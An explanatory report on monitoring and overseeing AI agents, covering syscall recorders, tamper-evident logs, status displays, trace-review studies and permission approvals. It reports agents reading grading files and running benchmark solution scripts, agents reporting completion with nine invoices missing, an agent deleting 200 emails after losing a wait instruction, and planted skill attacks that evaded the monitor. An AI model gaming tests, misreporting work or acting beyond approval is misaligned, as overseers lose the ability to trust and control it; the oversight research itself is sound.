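AgentSpy uses the counts to compare runs. For each type of resource, it calculates what share of each run's activity went to each item. It then compares the two runs' shares of each item and divides the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose one run makes 5/6 of its connections to Crossref and 1/6 to another database, while a second run splits its connections equally between the two. The smaller shares add up to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and the larger to 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3, so the similarity is 0.5. Runs with identical proportions score 1, and runs with nothing in common score 0. The overall score is the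 average of the scores for commands, files and hosts.

Bühler and colleagues tested this on 77 tasks with three models, running each task three times. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs in a set from the same task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that mixed in a very different task. This shows the counts carry information about behaviour, though telling two unrelated tasks apart is an easy test.

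In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test of the final result. Two of the researchers read the records of these runs and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations (18%). In six, the agent had read the files used for grading, and in two it had run the benchmark's own solution script. In 15 of the 88 (17%), the agent had reached the result without using some or all of the guidance supplied.

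The 18% figure includes some harmless behaviour. One flagged agent had searched the web for suspicious citations after its database lookups failed, which many people would consider part of the job. The six cases involving grading files are more serious, and all came from one model. When the purpose of an action was unclear, the researchers also had to check the harness log, because a record of system calls doesn't include the reasons for them.

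The security test of AgentSpy used five types of attack planted in skills. It ran each type five times, and included another 25 runs in which nothing told the agent to carry out the attack. The test deliberately used an older model known to be susceptible. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 attack runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses were the same type of attack, in which a script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a tool for storing and sharing code. The change stayed inside the agent's permitted folder and would do harm only when someone later sent code to that address.

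That failure is one reason even a complete record of system calls isn't a record of effects. Some effects come later, and others happen on computers where the recorder isn't running. If the reconciliation agent sends a payment request, the system calls show a connection to the bank, and the harness may receive a reply that the bank has accepted the request, but only the bank's ledger shows whether the money moved.

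The monitoring had no detectable effect on how long the agents took, but their times varied so much that, with ten runs per condition, the experiment could have detected only a large slowdown. AgentSpy also assumes that the operating system and the harness are trustworthy, and it has been tried with only one harness. It is most useful today for testing an agent or a skill before use, and for deployed agents that already run in an isolated machine.

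### A three-entry hash chain

Someone who wants to hide the change to supplier 418 could edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes the fingerprints of all later entries.

A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint. The first entry uses 1 as the previous fingerprint.

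| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| S-4 opened invoice 388 | 31 × 1 + 388 = 419 | 419 |
| D-9 changed supplier 418 | 31 × 419 + 418 = 13,407 | 407 |
| R-17 emailed totals for 203 invoices | 31 × 407 + 203 = 12,820 | 820 |

Suppose someone changes "supplier 418" to "supplier 481". Recomputing the second fingerprint now gives 470, which doesn't match the stored 407. If they replace that fingerprint too, the third comes out as 773 instead of the stored 820. Deleting the second entry would make the last fingerprint 192, which also doesn't match the stored one.

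The toy formula is easy to cheat because supplier 1418 also gives 407. Real systems apply a function such as SHA-256 to the full text of each entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint and produce a valid chain ending in 773. The team will notice only if it has stored the original final fingerprint, 820, somewhere the forger can't reach, such as with an outside company. The team also needs that stored fingerprint to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, because the shorter chain is valid too.

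Hashing cannshow that the log was complete or true when it was written. If the recorder never wrote down the change to supplier 418, the log has two entries, with fingerprints 419 and 192, and every check passes. A false entry would also pass. To look for omissions, the team has to compare the log with one kept by somebody else. If the accounts database shows 15 changes by D-9 and the harness log shows 14, the harness log is missing an entry.

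### The cost of keeping everything

The contents of an agent's steps usually take up far more storage than the number of steps would suggest. A typical run has between tens and a few hundred spans, according to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), with 64 in one example. But a harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again at each call, so a recorder that saves the full input each time stores the same messages repeatedly. If every call adds 2,000 tokens, a run with 100 calls produces 200,000 tokens of new material, but the recorder stores 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens. Saving each message once and referring back to it avoids this fiftyfold increase.

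In the AgentSpy experiments, the 693 runs in the comparison of tasks used around 2 billion tokens, or nearly 3 million each. At four characters per token, a full copy of every input and output would take roughly 12 megabytes per run. A firm with 10,000 such runs a day would collect about 120 gigabytes daily, before counting system calls. Many companies can afford to store that much data, but searching it is slower and more expensive, and confidential material accumulates in it.

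Many operators keep only a random sample of traces, which is enough to estimate average response times but misses most rare failures. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails and the operator keeps 1% of runs at random. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 fail, and on average the operator keeps one of those. The chance of keeping none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a supplier asks about a particular payment made by the agent, there is a 99% chance that the operator didn't keep the trace.

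Operators can decide whether to keep a trace when a run begins or after it ends. Deciding at the start uses fewer resources, but the attributes that OpenTelemetry recommends having ready for this decision, such as the operation and the model, are poor predictors of whether the run will fail. Waiting until the end lets the operator keep every run that contains an error or took unusually long, but those criteria wouldn't have kept the October trace, in which every step succeeded. Splitting a job into several traces also makes a complete record less likely to survive. If a subagent starts a new trace and the operator keeps each trace with an independent 10% chance, both traces will survive only 1% of the time.

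A better rule is to decide what to keep based on each action's consequences. The operator can keep a short record of every action that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, an email or an edit to a supplier's details, and sample only the bulky contents of the rest. For risky actions, it should also keep the model call immediately before the action, since the team would look there for the forged invoice.

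### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's message history, working files and list of open tasks at one moment. If the harness saves one before the scan reader starts, and someone later notices that nine amounts are missing, the team can restore the checkpoint and repeat the work from there, without fetching the payments or reading the other 172 invoices again. Checkpoints also let an agent like Prakash's, which waits weeks for a delivery, continue after the computer it runs on restarts.

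Restoring a checkpoint resets only what the checkpoint contains. The email to the finance director stays sent, and the change to supplier 418 stays in the database unless the team reverses it separately. An agent restored to a point before the email has no record of sending it and might send it again, so the harness needs a separate list of completed external actions to check before it acts.

A restored agent may also behave differently the second time. In the AgentSpy tests with one of OpenAI's models, repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60. An investigator who wants to know what happened in October should therefore replay the model's recorded outputs instead of asking the model for new ones. The team should also keep the trace of the abandoned attempt, because it is the only record of how the first email reached the director's inbox.

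## What should people see of an agent's task and progress?

At 10:25 on the morning of the October job, the clerk wants to know whether the totals are nearly ready. A full trace would be of little use, because the clerk has other work and will only glance at a screen. Suppose the screen shows the agent's name, a green dot and the word "working". It doesn't show that the agent finished its draft email more than two minutes ago and is waiting for permission to send it, or that nine invoices are missing.

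### Alive, active, advancing, finished

A green status dot could mean that an agent is alive (its program still sends heartbeats), is active (it is making model or tool calls), is getting closer to its goal, or has reached it. Each of these needs its own evidence, since each can be true while the next is false.

| Signal | Evidence | How the next signal can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | A recent heartbeat | The program is running, but the agent is waiting for an answer |
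| Active | Recent model calls or tool calls | The scan reader keeps opening the same unreadable scan |
| Getting closer | New results that count towards the task | The agent has 203 amounts and needs 212 |
| Goal reached | A check of the result itself, such as correct totals in the director's inbox | |

*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) reports a real failure of this sort. A program on an office computer passed the checks on its role and host but stopped before starting the model, because its settings lacked the path to a credential. Displays can also lag behind the work. In the same system, a task may still appear as "running" after the agent's program has reported it complete, because the service is waiting for the result file.

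The four signals don't strictly build on one another. Prakash's ordering agent does nothing for three weeks while the goods are on their way, but the order is still on course. An agent's program may shut down after the agent reaches its goal, which stops the heartbeat. An alarm that goes off whenever an agent is quiet will therefore be wrong fairly often. It helps to show what the agent is waiting for and when that should arrive.

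### Task states in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, released by Google in April 2025, that lets one agent hand a task to another, possibly at a different company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) give 1.0.0 as the version behind the company's November release. The sending agent gets a description of the other agent, a task number, any messages and results, and the states the task passes through, of which version 1.0 has nine. It can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

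| State | Meaning | Who probably has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The agent |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | The agent |
| Input required | The agent needs information to continue | Whoever can answer |
| Auth required | The agent needs some authentication | Whoever holds the credential |
| Completed | The task is finished | Whoever checks the result |
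| Failed | The task ended with an error | Whoever decides about a retry |
| Canceled | The task stopped before it finished | Nobody |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | Whoever asked for it |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown or indeterminate | Whoever can find out |

The completed, failed, canceled and rejected states are terminal. A task in one of these states can't accept another message or a request to cancel, and sending either returns an error. Google Cloud notes that an agent may reject a task after starting it, once it finds that it can't or won't proceed.

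The agent itself reports that a task is "completed". In a sample program that Ghumare reproduces, the code calls the agent, attaches whatever it returns as the result and sets the state to completed without checking the result. The October job would also have been marked completed, with nine invoices missing.

### Waiting, blocked and unknown

An agent that is waiting for an answer can look like a busy one. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. The developers most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. One described returning to a session to find that "it's stuck there". A separate status for waiting makes the problem visible, especially if it includes the question and the name of someone who can answer it. In an early version of A2A, Google similarly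 asked that an agent lacking a credential for another system attach details of what it needs.

"Blocked" differs from "input required" because no answer from the clerk will help. If the bank's service is down, marking the task "input required" would lead the clerk to try to fix something they can't. Marking it "failed" would end a task that could continue in an hour, and marking it "working" would hide the outage. A2A has no "blocked" state. The agent can describe the outage in the message that accompanies a status update, but a program that reads only the state will miss it. AZOWL has a separate "blocked" value for tasks with a recorded condition that prevents progress.

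An "unknown" status is most clearly useful after a crash. Suppose the harness stops just after asking the mail server to send the totals, before the server replies. If the display shows "failed", somebody may send the email again, and if it shows "completed", the director may never get it. Hong tested a similar case by stopping a program after a mock service had made a delivery but before the confirmation arrived. When the restarted program could look up the delivery by its number, it found the receipt with one query; otherwise it stopped and left the delivery for a person to reconcile. Hong ran only four of these trials, two on AZOWL and two on a comparison system, and none produced a second delivery.

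A2A's "unspecified" is a weak version of this state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines it as "unknown or indeterminate", but Ghumare explains that it exists because the data format needs a value for zero. A crashed agent can't report that its state is unknown, so the monitoring software has to change the display once the last report is too old to rely on. Otherwise the last "working" status stays on the screen indefinitely.

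### Progress without a percentage

A percentage can measure progress only when the total amount of work is known. The agent has 212 files to read, so once it has read 172, 81% accurately describes that part of the job. Suppose the clerk then asks it to find out why a supplier's payment never arrived. The agent plans five steps and completes four, and the display shows 80%. The fourth step reveals that someone changed the supplier's bank details, so the agent needs five more steps. The display drops to 40%, although none of the agent's work has been undone. The 80% was wrong because nobody could have known the length of the job at that point.

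Counting steps also gives a two-second lookup the same weight as a day of negotiation. Asking the agent for an estimate avoids the counting, but the estimate is only text generated by the model.

Milestones with evidence are a partial solution. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a display for research groups with dozens of projects. One agent drafts a checklist for each project and gives every item a share of the total. The agents doing the work then write a short receipt for each result, with its supporting files. The software counts a receipt only after checking that the items it names are on the current checklist, that the supporting files are stored within the project, and that each file matches its digital fingerprint.

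In one simulated example, test runs for comparison make up 30% of a project, and a new receipt raises the number of finished runs from 17 to 23 out of 30. The progress bar rises by 6/30 of 30 points, or 6 points, from 58.4% to 64.4%. Before that receipt, earlier receipts supported 47 of the 58.4 points. The other 11.4 came from an agent's estimate, which the display shows in a lighter shade with its date.

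This still produces a percentage, but users can trace each part of it. The total depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. A matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since the agent submitted it, so the file could still be wrong. The main gain is that a checklist for the whole project includes work nobody has started. One real hardware project stood at 25% although all 30 of its component checks had passed, because the integration work was unfinished and a storage problem was blocking the quality tests. A display that counted only passed component checks would have shown 100%. About 30 people in the lab use the software, and Ye and colleagues have not yet compared it with an ordinary table of projects.

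Other measures of progress don't need a checklist. One is the time since the last verified change, which keeps growing when an agent is stuck in a loop, however many tool calls it makes. This time is most useful when compared with an expected duration. Developers in the ParallelPilot interviews became suspicious when a step that should take two or three minutes had taken more than ten.

The percentage of budget used is meaningful because the limit was set in advance. It measures resource use, not progress, so it belongs beside the milestones. An agent that has used 80% of its budget and reached one of four milestones needs attention. A list of open questions shows what the agent hasn't resolved. The list may well grow early on, as the agent discovers what the task involves, and this isn't necessarily a bad sign. A question that has stayed open for most of the run is more worrying.

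### A status record at 10:25

The finance-systems team could replace the green dot with a record like the one below. Each value is observed (recorded independently of the model's own account), inferred (worked out from observations by a person or program) or stated by the agent.

| Field | Value at 10:25 | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reconcile October's invoices and email the totals | Observed | The clerk's request |
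| Agent and authority | R-17, under grant G1 | Observed | The grant record |
| Last heartbeat | 10:24:50 | Observed | The harness |
| Last activity | Draft email, finished at 10:22:40 | Observed | The trace |
| State | Waiting for permission to send | Inferred | A finished draft with no step after it |
| Files found | 212 | Observed | The file listing |
| Amounts returned | 172 + 31 = 203 | Observed | Tool and subagent results |
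| Files without an amount | 212 − 203 = 9 | Inferred | The two rows above |
| Invoices matched to payments | 203 of 203 | Stated | The agent's draft |
| Last verified change | Bank details of supplier 418, at 10:21 | Observed | The accounts database |
| Budget used | 23 of 60 minutes | Observed | The harness's clock |
| Open questions | None | Stated | The agent's last message |
| Time to finish | One minute after approval | Stated | The agent's estimate at 10:22 |
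| Summary | October invoices reconciled | Stated | The agent's last message |

The agent's summary and "203 of 203" both look fine. The problem appears in the row with the nine files, which is calculated with one subtraction. This calculation relies on the assumption that every file should yield one amount. The inference would be wrong if some of the files were duplicates, so the label includes an instruction for the clerk to check before raising an alarm.

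"Observed" also has limits. The harness observed that the scan reader returned 31 amounts, but not whether they match the scans. The database shows that supplier 418's bank details changed, but not whether they should have. Still, a clerk who asked for a reconciliation and sees an edit to a supplier's bank details has reason to question it then, rather than a week later when the supplier phones.

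The state is inferred here only because nobody set up the harness to record the wait. If the harness logged each permission request, the state would be observed. What the person granting permission should see is a separate subject.

### Following a task through several agents

R-17's total depends on the scan reader, S-4. R-17 could monitor S-4 directly, by asking for its status or receiving updates, or indirectly, by counting the amounts that appear in a shared folder. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the indirect approach as less intrusive but possibly less precise, and less feasible where the delegator can't see the whole environment. If the folder holds 31 amounts and the number hasn't changed for five minutes, R-17 can tell that something is wrong but not what. S-4 could report that it can't read nine of the scans, if it has noticed. It makes sense to use both methods, because a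 mismatch between S-4's status and the folder can reveal a problem that neither would show alone.

According to Ghumare, A2A supports direct monitoring in three ways. The sender can poll, or ask for the task's state at intervals, which works behind almost any firewall, but the answer can be out of date by up to one interval. It can keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen, as long as the connection lasts. Or it can register a web address to which the other agent sends updates, and should expect some of them to arrive twice. By default, a sender that submits a task gets no reply until the task ends or needs something, so a twenty-minute job can look like a dead connection.

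The delegator also has to choose between checking only the outcome and following the process. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends following the process, which takes more resources, when a task is long or critical or when the method matters as much as the result. It suggests that the parties agree before the work starts on how often the agent will report.

Work is harder to monitor when it passes through a longer chain of agents. Suppose a manufacturer's agent gives contracts to a translation company's agent, which passes some of them to an agent at a third firm. The manufacturer may have no contract with the third firm and no view of its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the translation company's agent should monitor the third firm's agent and send a signed summary up the chain, for example that a subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87. The manufacturer would then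 rely on a trusted outside body to certify the translation company's monitoring. This proposal has not been tested in an experiment. The signature would prove who wrote the summary but not that the score is accurate, so the manufacturer's status record should still mark the score as stated, even if the translation company measured it carefully.

### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators use the term situation awareness for how well a person knows what is going on. They usually divide it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what those facts mean together, and projecting what will happen next. At 10:25 the clerk might perceive that there are 212 files but only 203 amounts. Understanding means realising that the totals leave out nine invoices. Projecting means foreseeing that the director will use the wrong totals once someone approves the email.

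Most agent displays help mainly with perceiving. The row for files without an amount does more, because the software has already made the comparison. A display could help with projection by showing the next action and whether anyone can undo it, for example "next: send email to finance director, cannot be recalled".

### Displays for people who run several agents

The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed most commonly ran three agent sessions at once. They tiled terminal windows across two or three monitors, watched for spinners to stop, and kept notes on what each agent was supposed to be doing. One developer could no longer remember what they had asked the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it.

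ParallelPilot gathers this information in one place. Before the work starts, it proposes which tasks can run side by side and which would edit the same file. During the work, a dashboard sorts tasks into done, running and next. A running task is blue and shows the files it has touched and a one-line summary. A task that needs an answer turns yellow, blinks and shows the agent's question. A task the agent has reported as finished turns green, with a prompt for the developer to inspect the result. One click opens the agent's own window. Language models write the summaries and pick out the tasks that seem to need attention, so much of the dashboard counts as inferred by the standard of the status record.

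Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, who each had 20 minutes for six small coding tasks with it and another 20 minutes for six without it.

| Measure | Without | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
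| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, but the others were significant and large. Because the experiment tested the whole tool, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the dashboard and how much from the planning. Nobody had to review the code, and the researchers only lightly checked that each completed task corresponded to a real change, so understanding less of the work would not have hurt a developer's results.

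Some participants did seem to understand less. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work. Two said that their usual setup helped them remember the work because they had to figure out what each agent was doing every time they switched windows. In terms of situation awareness, the tool seems to have helped people perceive more without improving their understanding as much.

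AZOWL shows programs and tasks in separate views. The fleet view groups programs by machine and shows when each last reported, while the task view follows one piece of work. This separation is sensible because it makes it harder to mistake a program's regular reports for progress on its task. Hong's 28 test runs covered approvals, task handovers and recovery, but did not measure whether the views help operators notice anything.

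### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

People may be able to understand an agent's work from its trace when a dashboard isn't enough, but traces can be long. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents output 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find mistakes when a trace is presented in different ways. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its normal display shows the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions next to screenshots.

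In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time: putting a pizza in an online cart, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, ten of them in the aquarium task. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the cart contained two.

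People sometimes saw a problem and let it pass, so these figures don't measure detection alone. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing and decided five were "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted as the work went on.

The second study gave people finished runs and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. It compared three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. People could also see the full trace at any time.

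| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst. It showed little except the process, and an agent can carry out a step badly even when the sequence of steps is sensible. But each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also disagreed about what helped. On average they liked the full trace least but ranked it as the best support for checking.

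In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace in one display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark for "unknown" or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this display for four and a close copy of the original for the other four.

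Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the study was small and the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display (calculated from the published averages), so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

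More troubling, average confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.64 with the old display to 4.82 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. The interval for this effect only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations), and the effect rests on 11 missed errors per display. With the old display, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new display, their confidence was about the same for right answers (4.71) and wrong ones (4.82), so a manager could no longer use it to help judge whether an accepted answer was right.

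The setting may have hidden a real benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which probably made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Designing for the errors people miss

The green ticks are the most likely cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. One participant said the display "just seems like it's 100% confident". In the terms of the status record, the agent's statements looked like observations. The remedy would be to reserve ticks for what another source has confirmed and give the agent's statements a plainer mark. This seems right, but none of these studies tested it, and people may learn to ignore the difference.

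Somewhat better evidence supports showing people what the agent did not find. Participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because only it showed what the agent couldn't find. The clerk's screen should show "no amount for nine files" at the top, above the totals. The clerk should also be able to open the nine scans from there in one click, since people seldom search a trace for something they don't already suspect.

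The display can also make people think before they see the agent's verdict. For example, it might ask the clerk how many invoices October should have before showing the totals. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying such prompts, which have reduced overreliance on AI advice in other research. But the prompts take time, and a clerk who answers the same question forty times a day will stop thinking about it, so they suit the few results where a mistake would be serious.

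Whoever buys or builds a display should test it with planted errors and count how many of them users catch. Speed and satisfaction are poor substitutes for this test, because ParallelPilot's users were faster and happier but didn't feel more in control, and the new trace display didn't change how many errors people found. Some checks shouldn't depend on a reader. The harness can compare the 212 files with the 203 amounts and hold the email until someone has accounted for the nine missing amounts.

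## What should people see before and after they approve an action?

At 10:31 the clerk approved the email with October's totals, and the agent sent it two seconds later. Ten minutes earlier the records agent, D-9, had changed supplier 418's bank details without asking anyone. Suppose the log marks both actions "approved". The clerk read a draft of the email and clicked a button to approve it, but the harness allowed the bank change because of a choice the clerk made in June. An agent had wanted to correct a supplier's phone number, the clerk clicked "always allow", and the harness has permitted every change to a supplier record since then.

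### What an approval record should contain

One word can't distinguish these approvals, so each action needs its own record of its approval state.

| Field | Email to the finance director | Change to supplier 418 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | Send this draft, with these totals, to this address | Replace the old bank details with the new ones |
| Who or what approved it | The clerk, at 10:31:00 | A standing rule that the clerk created in June |
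| What the approver saw | The full draft | A correction to another supplier's phone number |
| Scope | This draft, once | Any change to any supplier record |
| Expiry | 10:41, or as soon as the draft changes | None |
| Does the action run match the one reviewed? | Yes | Nobody reviewed this action |

The approver can also be a classifier, a model that reads each request and decides whether to let it through. The record should then name the classifier and its version, so that nobody mistakes its decision for a person's.

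The row for what the approver saw matters even when everything else is in order. The clerk's approval matched the email exactly, but the totals left out nine invoices and nothing in the draft showed this.

Standing rules are easy to create and forget. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and nothing narrows it again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules permit almost anything, because a rule that lets an agent run any Python script lets it do whatever a script can do. An expiry date on each rule and a page listing the active ones would at least have given the clerk a chance to notice the rule from June.

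The harness should compare the action it is about to run with the one the person reviewed, and ask again if they differ. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) lists seven things an approval should fix: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry. Checking them can stop a second agent from using permission meant for the first, but it can't guarantee that the action will have the effects the approver expected. If the clerk approves an email to a mailing list and someone has added outside consultants to that list, all seven fields match and the totals still leave the firm. Wang found gaps of this kind in ordinary coding work, with no attacker involved.

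An unapproved action also has an approval state: it may be waiting for a decision, someone may have denied it, or an earlier approval may have expired. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have converged on requiring the agent to pause before a consequential action and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Some platforms also let the person edit the request before it runs, in which case the record should contain the edited version.

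### The agent that lost its instruction to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but deleted more than 200 emails once she connected it to her main one. Screenshots on the programmer Simon Willison's blog show her asking what it was doing while it ran commands to delete mail in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

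According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost the instruction to wait during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it. A small test inbox is less likely to reach that limit, which may be why the agent had behaved well for weeks. This account rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, but the same kind of failure has been reported elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. In 38 of these, the agent had ignored an instruction, which a better model might do less often. In 28, an instruction had dropped out of the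 agent's context, so even a better model couldn't have followed it.

Approval state should therefore be stored in the harness or the outside service, where compaction can't remove it. If the mail account had rejected deletions that lacked a matching approval record, the emails would have stayed in place even after the agent lost the instruction. The stop control should be there too, because Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were only more text for the model to process.

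Locking one tool isn't enough. OpenClaw was deleting mail with terminal commands, and in 77 of the 290 reports the harness's restrictions on its built-in tools didn't cover such commands. The safest arrangement for a task like Yue's is probably a login that can read and label mail but not delete it.

### Do people read what they approve?

Even a harness that perfectly enforces a person's decision achieves little if the person clicks "approve" without reading. Writers on agents call it approval fatigue when people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

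Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful reviewers could have a similar rate. If one request in fifty were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 98%. The 97% figure is suspicious because the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. People seem to engage more with a question about the direction of the work than with one about a single command. But they also reject plans because they want something else, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

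Many users stop answering approval prompts as they gain experience. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber treats this as a deliberate change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, while the news site The Decoder describes the increase in interventions as small. Both readings fit the numbers, which come from different people at different stages and don't measure whether the interruptions came in time.

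To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, someone has to plant some. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a workspace set up for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code. The counts it published yield this breakdown:

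| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. Blocking a command whenever either a tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

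The 13.6% rate may not apply to people in general. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the study. The testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial workspace, so they had no files of their own to lose and had a reason to finish quickly. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few people are consistently careful or many are occasionally careful. The decline with session length is also harder to interpret, because it compares testers who saw the command early with others who saw it late. A reviewer who blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study.

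Still, the gap is so wide that these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse it. The commands were clearly dangerous, and dangerous commands are often harder to recognise in real use.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June with manual approval to those in auto mode, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded both the harm and how clearly the user had asked for it. This evidence is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are of little use for estimating how often harm occurs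 overall.

### What practitioners report

People's own accounts of their habits are more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people probably overrate their own diligence and the respondents were volunteers.

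The interviews partly explain this. One practitioner complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another stopped caring because the requests were always similar. But in the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. A good approval system would reserve people's attention for such requests, but most current systems use it on routine commands first.

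Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some systems learn from past clicks what to permit. If the clerk hurriedly approved forty changes to supplier records, the system would learn that the clerk wants such changes to go through, although the clerk never considered whether they should.

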